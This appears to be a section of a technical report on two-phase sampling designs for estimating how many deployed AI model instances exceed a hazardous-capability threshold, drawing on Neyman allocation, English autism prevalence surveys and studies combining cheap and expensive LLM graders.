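Each stratum gets tests in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the price of a test there. If all tests cost the same, the price drops out and the rule is called Neyman allocation, after Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Others found it earlier. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* lists Gram in 1883, Tschuprow in 1923 and Kowalsky in 1924 as forerunners.

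In the example fleet, with exceedance rates of 10% and 0.1%, the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is 0.3 in the flagged stratum and about 0.0316 in the unflagged one. Multiplying by the stratum sizes, 20,000 and 980,000, gives 6,000 and 30,975. The flagged stratum should therefore receive 6,000/36,975 of the 2,000 tests, or 325, leaving 1,675 for the unflagged stratum. A flagged instance is still about 9.5 times as likely to be tested as an unflagged one.

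The cost of a full test may differ between strata. Flagged instances might have larger memories and more tools, which would make them harder to copy into a sealed environment. If a test cost $2,000 in the flagged stratum and $500 in the unflagged one, the best split of a $1 million budget would be 140 flagged tests and 1,440 unflagged ones.

The price of a test may also depend on which other instances are in the sample. Kuusela recounts how Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, at the Census Bureau in the 1940s, designed surveys around such costs because sending interviewers to scattered addresses was expensive. They noticed that neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one block usually give less information than ten in different places. A fleet has a similar structure if many instances belong to one company. Suppose a test costs $500, of which $300 pays for a sealed copy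 of the company's tools. Testing five of its instances together, sharing one copy, then costs $1,300, or $260 each. Grouping multiplies the variance by about 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a company. The saving is worthwhile as long as ρ is below about 0.23, but a shared adapter could easily push it above that.

### How much a bad split costs

The true prevalence in the example fleet is 0.298%. The table compares five ways to use 2,000 full tests, with standard errors in percentage points of prevalence.

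| Design | Flagged tests | Unflagged tests | Weight of an unflagged instance | Standard error | Exceedances found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no screen | – | – | 500 | 0.122 | 6 |
| Strata with equal selection probabilities | 40 | 1,960 | 500 | 0.118 | 6 |
| Best split | 325 | 1,675 | 585 | 0.083 | 34 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 0.100 | 101 |
| Mostly flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 0.219 | 180 |

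Exceedances are common in the flagged stratum, but giving it 1,800 tests produces the worst estimate in the table. Each of the remaining 200 tests then represents 4,900 of the 980,000 unflagged instances, so each exceedance found there adds 4,900 to the estimated total. In about 82% of draws these tests find none, and the fleet estimate then averages 2,000, which omits all 980 exceedances in the unflagged stratum. The extra tests in the flagged stratum do little to improve the estimate, because that stratum contributes only a sixth of the variance under the best split, which gives it 325 tests.

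Any plan that leaves fewer than about 660 tests for the unflagged stratum is less precise than a simple random sample of the whole fleet, which needs no screen. Above that threshold, the allocation can be some way from the optimum of 1,675 tests and still improve on the simple random sample. The equal split gives the unflagged stratum 675 fewer tests than the optimum, yet its variance is still a third lower than that of the simple random sample.

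The screen also does little if the developer uses it only to form strata and gives every instance the same chance of selection. This removes only the variance between strata, which is 6.5% of the total, because a yes-or-no property that occurs in 0.3% of a population varies mostly within any strata an imperfect screen can form. The best split of full tests among the strata reduces the variance by 54%, so most of the screen's value for estimation comes from unequal selection probabilities.

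Developers must choose the split before they know the rates. If a developer assumes the unflagged rate is 1 in 10,000 when it is actually 1 in 1,000, the rule would assign about 760 tests to the flagged stratum and 1,240 to the unflagged one, and the standard error would be 0.090 points instead of 0.083. This tenfold error therefore reduces precision by about a tenth. Assuming a rate of zero would be far more damaging, because the rule would then assign no tests to the unflagged stratum.

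### What a screen is worth

Suppose a full test costs $500 and a screen costs 5 cents. The 2,000 full tests then cost $1 million, and screening the fleet adds $50,000. The assumed $500 is low compared with the earlier estimate of $3,550 for the cyber tasks alone.

Without a screen, the developer would need about 4,345 tests to match the precision of the best split. The screen saves 2,345 tests, worth about $1.17 million, so screening every instance saves money if it costs less than about $1.17 per instance. This limit rises in proportion to the price of a test, so at $3,550 a test it would be about $8.30.

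This calculation assumes the developer can pay for screening on top of 2,000 tests. If the total budget is fixed at $1 million, the limit is lower, about 54 cents. Screening the fleet at that price would leave $460,000, enough for 920 tests, which under the best split are about as precise as 2,000 tests on instances chosen at random.

A better screen is worth much more. Hankin, Mohr and Newman (2019), in *Multi-phase sampling*, state that the accuracy of a two-phase estimate of a proportion depends on the screen's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The example screen has a sensitivity of 67%. If its sensitivity were 90% and it still flagged 20,000 instances, the standard error with 2,000 tests at the new best split would fall from 0.083 to 0.053 points, and the break-even price would rise from $1.17 to about $4.20. With a sensitivity of one-third, the standard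 error would be 0.108 points and the break-even price only about 27 cents. Telemetry the service already collects could be worth using even then, but a short test of every instance could easily cost more than the break-even price.

### How many instances to screen

The developer can make an estimate by screening only part of the fleet, and Neyman's formula gives the best number of instances to screen. In the example fleet, a is about 0.0370 and b about 0.0139, and a full test costs 10,000 times as much as a screen. The best ratio is therefore 0.375 × 100, or about 37.5 screens per test. With 2,000 tests, the developer should screen about 75,000 randomly chosen instances.

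Screening only these 75,000 instances costs $3,750, compared with $50,000 for a complete screen, and raises the standard error from 825 instances to about 827. Spending the $46,250 saved on more tests and a few more screens would lower it to about 808. The gain is small because $46,250 pays for only about 92 tests. At 5 cents a screen, the choice between a partial and a complete screen makes little difference to the budget or the estimate.

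Screening only part of the fleet matters more when screening is expensive. At $1 an instance, a complete screen would cost as much as all the full tests. The formula then gives about 17,000 as the number of instances to screen. Screening that many would raise the standard error only to about 832 and would flag about 340 instances on average, barely enough for the 325 flagged tests. At still higher prices, the formula would give fewer screens than the tests require, and the developer would have to calculate the best combination the budget allows. The $1.17 limit therefore applies only to screening the whole fleet, and a partial screen can still be worthwhile above it.

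Screening every instance is useful mainly for finding dangerous ones. It costs $46,250 more than screening 75,000 and flags another 1,850 exceedances, at $25 each. Confirming them costs more. One flagged instance in ten exceeds the threshold, so finding an exceedance takes an average of ten tests, or $5,000. Among unflagged instances it takes 1,000 tests, or $500,000. Testing all 20,000 flagged instances would cost $10 million. A developer who can't afford that could restrict flagged instances without testing them, but this would restrict nine harmless instances for every dangerous one.

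### The best rate for testing screened instances

Neyman's calculation assumes a few strata, while Angelopoulos and colleagues solved the same problem for a cheap rater that gives a numerical prediction. They assume that new cases keep arriving and that the evaluator chooses how many get the cheap rating and what share of those also get the expensive one.

If every case has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best chance is

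π = √[ (cₛ/cₜ) × E / (V − E) ],

where V is the variance of the expensive ratings and E is the mean squared error of the cheap ones (the average squared difference between the two). The formula applies only if

E < V × cₜ / (cₜ + cₛ).

The cheap rating is useful only if it predicts the results well enough to justify its cost. If it doesn't, the evaluator should give every case the expensive rating. When cheap ratings cost almost nothing, the condition is roughly that E is smaller than V, which means a prediction has to come closer to the results than the population average does.

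The raw flag in the example fleet fails this condition. If the analyst treats it as a prediction of one for flagged instances and zero for the others, it misclassifies 18,000 harmless instances and 980 dangerous ones. Its mean squared error is 0.019, more than six times the variance of the results (0.003). Any screen for a rare property fails in this way if its false alarms outnumber the true cases. The analyst can fix this by converting the flag into a calibrated prediction of 10% for flagged instances and 0.1% for unflagged ones. The error then falls to about 93.5% of the variance, which meets the condition.

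With the calibrated prediction, the best rate is 3.8%. A $1 million budget would cover about 52,000 screens and slightly fewer than 2,000 tests. The variance would be only 6% lower than if the developer had spent it all on random tests, for the same reason that equal probabilities helped so little in the table.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived the best policy when the chance of a full test may vary from case to case. That chance is proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error for the case, capped at one, so the evaluator tests most often where the cheap rater is least reliable. In the example fleet, this means screening about 75,000 instances and fully testing 21.6% of the flagged ones and 2.3% of the unflagged ones, or about 323 flagged and 1,669 unflagged instances. This is practically the same plan as Neyman's, but the newer result is more general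 because it also covers continuous scores and probabilities that would otherwise exceed one.

Wang, Wang and Miao (2023), in *A Maximin Optimal Approach for Sampling Designs in Two-phase Studies*, obtained a similar rule for when the share of expensive measurements is fixed. The chance of selection is proportional to the standard deviation that remains once the cheap measurements are known, again capped at one. Their rule applies to many quantities besides a mean, such as correlations and treatment effects.

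All these rules need figures that the developer lacks at the start, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call their policies "oracle" policies. The usual solution, which Wang and colleagues recommend, is a pilot sample. The developer tests a few instances at random, estimates the unknown figures and then sets the remaining probabilities.

### Testing in waves

A pilot sample turns the survey into at least two waves. Later waves can use earlier results, but their selection probabilities then depend on those results, which makes ordinary weights harder to justify. Discarding the pilot would avoid this problem but waste the full tests already run. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, construct weights that let the analyst keep every wave.

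In their scheme, each instance has its own independent chance of selection in each wave, and evaluators do not repeat a test that they have already done. Let πᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the chance for instance i in wave k. If the first wave selects the instance, its first-wave weight is 1/πᵢ⁽¹⁾. If the second wave selects it and the first did not, its second-wave weight is

1 / [ (1 − πᵢ⁽¹⁾) × πᵢ⁽²⁾ ].

Otherwise, the weight for that wave is zero. The weight for a later wave includes one factor of 1 − π for each earlier wave that did not select the instance. The final weight is an average of the wave weights, with shares c₁, c₂ and so on that add up to one. The analyst fixes the shares in advance, and Kluger and Bates suggest making them proportional to the expected wave sizes.

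These weights are correct on average because the second-wave probabilities are fixed once the first wave is over. An instance that the first wave missed therefore has an average second-wave weight of 1/(1 − πᵢ⁽¹⁾). The chance that the first wave missed it is 1 − πᵢ⁽¹⁾, so its average second-wave weight overall is one. The same is true of every wave, so each instance counts once on average in the final total. Some earlier work instead weights by the total probability of selection over all waves. Kluger and Bates weight wave by wave because it lets them prove that their estimates and confidence intervals are valid in large samples, even though later probabilities depend on earlier results.

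Suppose the developer of the example fleet begins with about 250 tests in each stratum and keeps 1,500 for the second wave. The first wave finds 25 exceedances among the flagged instances. It finds none among the unflagged, which happens in about 78% of draws. Applied literally, Neyman's rule would then give the unflagged stratum none of the new tests. Kluger and Bates prevent this by requiring every probability to stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. A simple safeguard is to plan as if the 250 unflagged tests had found half an exceedance, a rate of 0.2%. The rule then assigns about 181 of the new tests to the flagged stratum and 1,319 to the unflagged one.

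With shares of one quarter and three quarters for the two waves, the final weights are as follows.

| Stratum | Weight if tested in wave 1 | Weight if tested in wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 84 |
| Unflagged | 980 | 557 |

The weights keep the estimated total unbiased, but the confidence intervals are less certain. Kluger and Bates prove that their intervals are valid as the population grows while the minimum selection probability stays fixed. In this example, an unflagged instance has about a 1 in 740 chance of selection in the second wave, and the whole stratum yields one or two exceedances, too few for large-sample results to offer much assurance.

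Testing in waves also lengthens the survey, and the instances' memories keep changing in the meantime. Copying all one million instances on the list date would solve this but could be expensive. The developer can instead draw the second wave's random numbers on the list date and hide them from the people who set that wave's selection probabilities. If the second wave is capped at 5% of the flagged stratum and 0.5% of the unflagged one, only about 5,900 instances have numbers low enough to be selected, and the developer needs to copy only those.

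Ham and colleagues describe a more adaptive policy for a survey that must decide between two stated values of a prevalence, such as an acceptable one and an unacceptable one. For each item, the policy chooses between an AI rating, a human rating, and an AI rating followed by a human check if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. It stops once the evidence for one value is strong enough. The policy can skip the AI screen when going straight to a human rating is more efficient. But it also counts unchecked AI ratings as evidence, which requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. When this is unknown, Ham and colleagues estimate it from a pilot sample in which both the AI and a human rate every item. For hazardous capabilities, such a pilot would need enough true exceedances to show how often the screen misses them, which is difficult because they are so rare.

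### Several capabilities in one survey

A full test may cover several capabilities, and the best split for one can be bad for another. Suppose the screen detects signs of cyber capability but is unrelated to biological capability, which has a prevalence of 0.298% in both strata. The split of 325 and 1,675 gives a standard error of 825 instances for cyber. For biology it gives about 1,305, compared with 1,218 for a simple random sample.

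Wang and colleagues discuss one compromise, which is to minimise the sum of the variances. The chance of selection is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations for each capability. In this example, this method gives 180 tests to the flagged stratum and 1,820 to the unflagged one, with standard errors of about 851 for cyber and 1,254 for biology. It gives up a little precision on cyber and recovers more than half of the precision lost on biology.

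Wang and colleagues prefer a maximin design, which maximises the worst result across the quantities. They aim to improve on equal probabilities for every quantity at once, and they show that this is possible under mild conditions. It isn't possible here, because equal probabilities are already the best choice for a capability that the screen doesn't predict. A developer who wants better estimates for biology needs a second screen or more tests.

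### Estimating and finding with one budget

For a yes-or-no result, the standard deviation is highest when the chance of exceedance is 50% and falls towards zero as the chance approaches 100%. Neyman allocation therefore tests an instance that is 99% certain to exceed the threshold less often than one with a 50% chance. This is reasonable for estimation, because testing a near-certain case adds little information, but it is the wrong way to find dangerous instances. Estimation also does not call for testing any group in full on a budget of 2,000 tests. In the example fleet, Neyman allocation would test only about 2.7% of the instances in even a small group where each has a 50% chance of exceedance.

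A developer who wants both an estimate and a list of dangerous instances can begin by setting the largest acceptable standard error. The tests needed to achieve it go mainly to the unflagged stratum, and the remaining tests go to the most suspicious instances. These remaining tests find many more dangerous instances if a score ranks the flagged ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the score divides the flagged stratum into 4,000 instances with a 40% chance of exceedance and 16,000 with a 2.5% chance.

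| Aim | Tests of top 4,000 | Tests of other flagged | Tests of unflagged | Standard error (instances) | Exceedances found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 111 | 141 | 1,748 | 791 | 50 |
| Most found with a standard error of at most 1,000 | 877 | 84 | 1,039 | 1,000 | 354 |
| Most found | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | no estimate for the fleet | 800 |

The compromise finds seven times as many dangerous instances as the plan for the best estimate, but its standard error is about a quarter larger. It is still more precise than 2,000 random tests without a screen. The equal split in the earlier table had almost the same standard error but found only 101 exceedances, because it spread its flagged tests over all 20,000 flagged instances. The plan that tests only the top group finds 446 more dangerous instances than the compromise, and the developer could restrict each of them at once rather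 than leave it in service. However, that plan gives no information about the 1,380 exceedances outside the top group.

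## Surveys: two-phase studies of rare conditions in people

Psychiatric epidemiologists have long used two-phase sampling, because a clinical assessment takes a trained examiner an hour or more and most people assessed turn out not to have the condition. The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, a national survey of mental health in England, has used it for psychotic disorders since 1993 and for autism since 2007. Its autism work includes nearly every part of the design proposed for a fleet, although evidence about people applies to AI instances only by analogy.

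### The 2007 autism estimate

Interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses and selected one adult at random in each household. *Epidemiology of autism in adults across age groups and ability levels* (Brugha, Spiers and colleagues, 2016) reports that they completed interviews at 7,461 of 13,171 apparently eligible households, or 57%. During the interview, respondents filled in the AQ-20, a list of 20 statements such as "I find social situations easy". *Development and testing of methods for identifying cases of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Brugha, McManus and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers chose these items from a 50-item questionnaire, looking for the ones that best separated 304 people with an autism diagnosis from 1,761 Cambridge undergraduates.

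A higher AQ-20 score raised a respondent's chance of selection for phase two. Phase two also covered psychosis and two personality disorders, so the team calculated a selection probability for each of the four disorders and used the largest. It selected 849 people, of whom 630 (74%) took part and 618 completed the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS). The ADOS takes up to 90 minutes, during which a trained interviewer leads the person through set tasks and conversations and scores their behaviour. The team counted a score of 10 or more as autism.

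Among participants aged 18 and over, 14 men and 4 women reached that score. Brugha, McManus and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiology of autism spectrum disorders in adults in the community in England*, estimated a weighted prevalence of 9.8 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 16.5).

Without weights, the 18 cases in 618 assessments would give a prevalence of 2.9%, three times the published estimate, because phase two deliberately included more high scorers. Dividing the 18 cases by all 7,461 people in the sample would give only 0.24%, but that assumes nobody else was autistic. The published estimate corresponds to about 73 autistic people in the sample, so each identified case represents about four people on average, and roughly 55 of the 73 were not identified.

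The interval is about as wide as one from a simple random sample of 820 ADOS assessments, so screening 7,461 people gave the 618 assessments the precision of about a third more. The gain might have been larger if the selection had served autism alone, and the interval also includes uncertainty from other parts of the survey. But *Validating two survey methods for identifying cases of autism spectrum disorder* (Brugha, McManus and colleagues, 2011) found that the screen, the AQ-20, only weakly predicted ADOS cases. Diagnosed patients are probably easier to tell from Cambridge undergraduates than cases are from non-cases in the general public. A screen that a developer tuned on deliberately tampered instances could likewise predict poorly on ordinary ones.

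### Cases among low scorers

A few people with unremarkable questionnaires can have a large effect on the survey's estimate. In the 2023/4 round, the team selected everyone who scored at least 8 out of 17, 16% of those who scored 4 to 7, and nobody with a lower score unless another disorder qualified them (Toomse-Smith, Morris and colleagues, *Autism spectrum disorder*). A case in the top band therefore has a design weight of 1, and a case in the middle band has a weight of 6.25.

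Only about half of the selected people took part. If refusal was equally common in both bands, correcting for it raises the weights to about 2 in the top band and 12 in the middle band. One case in the middle band would then add 0.18 percentage points to the estimated prevalence. Six such cases would be enough for an estimate of 1%, compared with about 35 in the top band. These figures leave out the weights for refusals in phase one.

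The team counted everyone who scored 3 or less as not autistic. Some of these people took the ADOS because they were selected for phase two based on their answers about psychosis or eating disorders, but the team disregarded their ADOS results. The estimate therefore omits any autistic adult who scores below 4. If half of all adults scored that low and 1 in 500 of them were autistic, the estimate would be 0.1 percentage points too low. The disregarded results could be used as a rough check on the rule, though people with signs of another disorder are not a random sample of low scorers.

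Rachel Moseley, a psychologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, calls the survey's 1% a marked underestimate and suggests that 2% may be more realistic. The 2007 interval ends at 1.65%, so if she is right, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Other possible explanations are the rule for low scorers, refusals, and an assessment that overlooks some autistic people. The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey's *Autism Spectrum Disorders in Adults Living in Households Throughout England* put the 2007 prevalence at 1.8% for men and 0.2% for women, and Brugha and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that autism measures may miss more women.

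The household survey also excluded people in care establishments and people who could not manage a survey interview. To cover them, Brugha and colleagues used registers of adults with intellectual disability. They estimated that 39.3% of adults with moderate to profound intellectual disability were autistic. But this group makes up only 0.3% of the population, so including it raised the estimated prevalence only from about 1.0% to 1.1%. Similarly, a fleet survey that omitted a small group of instances, such as those on customers' own hardware, could miss a high rate of exceedance in that group even though the omission barely changed the estimate for the whole fleet.

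### Refusal between the phases

Dropout between the phases almost doubled from 2007 to 2023/4, even though the later survey had already lost more people at the first interview.

| | 2007 | 2023/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Household response to phase one | 57% | 29.4% |
| People interviewed | 7,461 | 6,912 |
| People selected for phase two | 849 | 1,742 |
| People who took part | 630 (74%) | 887 (51%) |
| ADOS assessments | 618 | 884 |
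| Weighted autism prevalence | 0.98% (0.30–1.65%) | No valid estimate |

The later participation figures come from the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey's own account of its 2023/4 round. Refusals widen the confidence interval by reducing the number of assessments. Compared with full participation, the interval would be about 16% wider at the 2007 participation rate and 40% wider at the 2023/4 rate.

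As in the fleet example, unequal refusal would bias the estimate. It would be too low if autistic people refused more often than others, and too high if they refused less often, perhaps because people who suspect that they are autistic welcome an assessment. For 2007, Brugha and colleagues report that earlier analyses found no evidence of bias from refusals. Such analyses can compare refusers and participants only on data recorded for both, which excludes ADOS scores because refusers have none.

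The way researchers ask for consent can affect participation. In the study of disability registers, researchers could telephone people in Leicestershire, but people in Lambeth and Sheffield had to contact the researchers to take part. Response was much higher in Leicestershire, which supplied 78 of the 83 participants living in private households. A developer that needs customers' permission to copy instances should expect a similar difference between asking them to opt in and letting them opt out.

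### An unreliable assessment

The survey team published an autism estimate for 2023/4 in November 2025 and withdrew the chapter containing it in May 2026. The analysis counted ADOS scores of 7 to 9 as autism and scores of 10 or more as no autism. The estimate was similar to those from earlier rounds, which may be why nobody noticed the error before publication.

Correcting it produced an implausibly large rise in autism since 2014, so Toomse-Smith and colleagues compared the interviewers. They excluded one who had completed only two interviews. Among the other six, the share of participants classified as autistic ranged from 0.5% to 30%, although the interviewers' groups of participants were similar in screening score, age and sex. Among the four interviewers in 2014, the share ranged from 0.7% to 2.6%, which chance could explain.

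The interviewers had all reached at least 80% agreement in training. During fieldwork, a manager independently scored three assessments by each interviewer and found no major problem, but those checks covered only about 20 of the 884 assessments. None of the interviewers had a psychology degree, which earlier rounds had required, though there is no direct evidence that this caused the differences. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the team could not rescore them and concluded that the data could not support a reliable estimate of prevalence.

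Random selection and correct weights cannot make up for an unreliable assessment. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimated prevalence. If true prevalence is 1% and examiners wrongly classify 1% of people without the condition as cases, the estimate is about twice the true figure.

The questionnaire cannot replace the missing estimate. Between 2007 and 2014, the share of adults who scored 8 or more rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, while estimated autism prevalence stayed at about 1%. By 2023/4 the share of high scorers was 20.4%, and among men with a common mental health condition such as depression it was 51.9%. Toomse-Smith and colleagues say the questionnaire may partly measure general distress. The number of flagged instances in a fleet could likewise rise for reasons unrelated to hazardous capability.

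### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a screen helps determine whom researchers assess, and they then judge the screen only from those people. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have a condition. A screen flags 60 of them and 990 of the others, so its sensitivity is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Researchers then assess everyone it flags and a random tenth of the rest.

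| Screen result | People with the condition | People without it | Assessed, with the condition | Assessed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 990 | 60 | 990 |
| Unflagged | 40 | 8,910 | 4 | 891 |

Among the assessed people, the screen flagged 60 of the 64 cases, which suggests a sensitivity of 94%. If the researchers had assessed only flagged people, sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%, because they would have found no missed cases. The false-positive rate looks too high, at 990 in 1,881, or 53%.

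Begg and Greenes's correction takes the rate of the condition among the people assessed in each screening group and applies it to the whole group. Here, 4 cases among the 895 unflagged people assessed imply 40 among all 8,950 unflagged people, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60 in 100. The estimate depends heavily on how many cases are found among those 895. Two would give 75%, and six would give 50%.

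The correction requires that, among people with the same screening result and similar other recorded characteristics, who gets assessed is unrelated to who has the condition. If doctors add unflagged patients who seem ill, the assessed group contains too many cases that the screen missed, and the screen looks worse than it is. The screen looks better than it is if people with the condition refuse assessment mainly in the unflagged group.

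The survey of software tools by Dabas and colleagues shows the bias in AI data. Their scanner had an apparent sensitivity of 93% among the tools they tested, but weighting lowers the estimate to about 61%.

The validation of the ADOS seems to have the same problem. Researchers selected 30 people with ADOS scores of at least 7 and 30 with lower scores, and a psychologist interviewed someone who knew each of them well. Brugha and colleagues analysed 56 of these interviews and reported that an ADOS threshold of 10 had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 86%, which match raw counts of 7 out of 7 and 42 out of 49. But only about 18 of the 618 people who took the ADOS reached 10, so even if all 18 were false alarms, the specificity among the 618 must have been at least about 97%. The reported specificity is probably lower because the researchers deliberately selected so many people with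 high ADOS scores.

### When two phases are better than one

Statisticians have long debated when a second phase is worthwhile, including W. Edwards Deming in a 1977 essay on screening in community surveys, Patrick Shrout and Stephen Newman in a 1989 paper on rare disorders, and Roseanne McNamee in a 2003 paper on the efficiency of two-phase designs.

Two phases can help because a random sample contains few people with a rare condition. But screening costs money, some people drop out before the assessment, and the cases the screen misses are scattered through a very large unflagged group. Researchers can use the screen's accuracy, its cost and the prevalence of the condition to work out whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

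Start with a free screen and the best division of assessments. If s is the screen's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the variance as a share of that from the same number of random assessments is approximately

[√(s × f) + √((1 − s) × (1 − f))]².

The first term comes from flagged people and the second from unflagged people. Prevalence does not appear in the expression, so a rare condition does not by itself make two phases more efficient. If false alarms are very rare, the expression is close to 1 − s, the share of cases the screen misses. A screen that misses half the cases can therefore reduce the variance by at most about half.

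The next table adds the cost of screening, for a condition with 1% prevalence. It gives the variance of the best two-phase survey as a percentage of that of a one-phase survey with the same budget. The cost ratio is the price of an assessment divided by the price of a screen.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Free screen | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 10 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
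| 90% | 1% | 17% | 23% | 41% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 39% | 54% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 83% | 98% | 8.8 |

Prevalence has some effect once screening costs money. With the screen in the middle row and a cost ratio of 10, the figure is 64% at a prevalence of 10%, 54% at 1%, and 53% at 0.1%. Below 1%, greater rarity barely affects the choice between the designs, but it makes the estimate from either design less precise relative to the true prevalence.

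In household surveys, the cost of visits often makes the cost ratio lower than the length of the questionnaire would suggest. If visiting a household costs half as much as conducting an assessment, the ratio cannot exceed three, even if the questionnaire itself costs nothing. The weakest screen in the table would then waste money. Screening is better value when interviewers are visiting anyway, as in the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, because adding 20 questions costs little. Even so, the variance of that survey's 2007 autism estimate was about 75% of what the same number of random assessments would have given, which is much closer to the table's figure for the weak screen than to those for the good ones.

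The table assumes that everyone takes part. A survey that assesses people at the first visit avoids losing them between phases, so one phase could be better even where the table shows two phases doing better. For a fleet with 5-cent screens and $500 tests, the cost ratio is 10,000, so the screen's accuracy matters far more than its price. If the screen were a short test costing $50, the ratio would be 10, and a screen with 50% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would reduce the variance by only 2%.

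### From people to AI instances

The correction for verification bias, like the weighting, applies to instances without change. Copying removes some of the practical difficulties of surveying people. Once a developer has permission to copy an instance, the copy can't miss an appointment or withdraw halfway through a long test. Evaluators can also give identical copies to several teams, which would reveal differences between the teams, like those between the 2023/4 interviewers, before those differences spoiled the survey. If the teams keep complete records of each test, other experts can regrade the tests later.

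Customers can still refuse access, and human experts may disagree about the quality of a plan or a laboratory procedure, whether they watch a person or read a model's transcript. Toomse-Smith and colleagues recommend monitoring each interviewer's distribution of scores during fieldwork and rescoring a larger share of assessments. A fleet programme could do both.

The greatest difference is that instances can change much faster than people. Interviewers for the 2007 survey worked throughout a calendar year, which was acceptable because autism is lasting and few adults would change category between the questionnaire and the assessment. An instance can change within days, and one update to the base model can change the whole fleet at once. Even if evaluators test copies made on the list date, their estimate may be out of date by the time they finish. A fleet survey would therefore need smaller,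 more frequent rounds, each with its own random draw.

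## Experiments: combining cheap and expensive graders in AI evaluation

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a smaller scale. They want to know how often a model's answers are correct, safe or better than a rival's, but can't afford to have an expert grade every answer. Many use another language model as a cheap grader. In a two-phase evaluation, the cheap grader scores every answer and a better, more expensive grader scores a random sample. The difference estimator uses that sample to correct the cheap scores. Researchers have tested such methods on data where every answer already had an expensive grade, so they could compare each estimate with the true value.

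Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed how misleading an uncorrected cheap grader can be. They replaced the correct answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with those of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. This greatly changed the ranking of the ten best models on a public leaderboard. On yes-or-no questions, the ranking can even reverse. If every tested model correctly answers all the questions the grader does, the models differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. Correct answers to those questions are marked as errors, so the best model ranks last.

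### Savings on five grading tasks

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried their testing rates on five tasks and compared the results with those from spending the whole budget on the expensive grader.

| Task | Quantity estimated | Cheap grader | Expensive grader | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 | Gemma 3 4B, a small language model | Majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash | Large |
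| Chatbot Arena, easy and hard cases only | The same | The same | The same | Large |
| Attributed Question Answering | Share of answers that are correct and supported by a cited text | T5, an older language model | People | Moderate |
| ImageNet | Accuracy of an image classifier | The classifier's own confidence | People | Large |
| Seahorse | Share of summaries faithful to their source | mT5, a multilingual version of T5 | People | Small |

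Chatbot Arena is a collection of head-to-head comparisons between language models, including 1,073 between these two. The method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points. It needed about 50% on a version with only easy and hard cases, meaning the quarter of cases where Gemma's certainty was highest and the quarter where it was lowest.

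An error of 0.05 is a modest target. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, so 100 random expensive grades are always enough to reach it, and the method reached it for the price of about 40. The savings grew as the team required more precision. In both Chatbot Arena tasks, however, the team treated another language model's verdicts as the truth, so the results do not show how well either grader matches human preferences.

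The 40% and 50% figures also depend on prior knowledge. The team set the testing rates using comparisons between other pairs of models, and a developer could similarly set the rates for a fleet from last quarter's survey. Without such data, the team estimated the rates by giving the first 200 cases to the expensive grader. The gains in accuracy were then smaller, partly because 200 expensive grades already bring the error down to 0.035 or less. For a rare property, 200 cases would be too few to start with. In the example fleet, where 0.298% of instances exceed the threshold, 200 random full tests would find no such instance about 55% of the time.

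The team compared a fixed testing rate with one that rises with the cheap grader's estimated uncertainty. The uncertainty-based rate did only slightly better on Chatbot Arena and Attributed Question Answering, and about the same on ImageNet. It helped more on the easy and hard cases, where uncertainty varied more. The team also tested an ideal version that was given the cheap grader's true error on each case. This version often did much better, which suggests that poor uncertainty estimates were a large part of the reason for the small gains. On Seahorse, however, even the ideal version gained little because the cheap grader was so weak.

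This result differs from the one for the example fleet, where unequal selection chances provided most of the screen's value, because the outcomes there are much rarer in one stratum than in the other. If the cheap grader's predicted chance of a win ranges from 50% to 90%, the best testing rates differ by a factor of only 1.7. In the example fleet, the chance of exceedance is 10% in one stratum and 0.1% in the other, so the best rates differ by a factor of 9.5.

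Overconfidence is the most harmful error in an uncertainty estimate because it gives low testing rates to cases that the cheap grader often gets wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the variance stays close to the ideal as long as the estimated rates are not much too low for these cases. Raising all the rates protects against overconfidence, but it sends more cases to the expensive grader, which uses up the savings.

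### Choosing cases in waves

Kluger and Bates tested their wave-by-wave weights in five simulations, none of which used AI graders. In three of them, the cheap measurements were predictions of things like tree cover or night-time light, made from satellite images. A fourth used predictions of which protein regions lack a fixed structure, and the fifth used artificial data. The expensive measurements covered 10% of the units in four simulations and 25% in the protein one. The first wave was a uniform random sample that took a quarter or a third of the budget, and later waves concentrated on the units that seemed most informative.

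They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with those from a single uniform wave of the same expected size, corrected in the same way. Sampling in waves consistently reduced the error. In the best cases, it reduced the error as much as taking about 1.8 times as many expensive measurements would, which makes a confidence interval about 25% narrower. Going from two waves to six helped modestly in some simulations, and going to 26 had no clear further benefit. Needing only a few waves is useful for a fleet survey, because each extra wave gives the instances more time to change.

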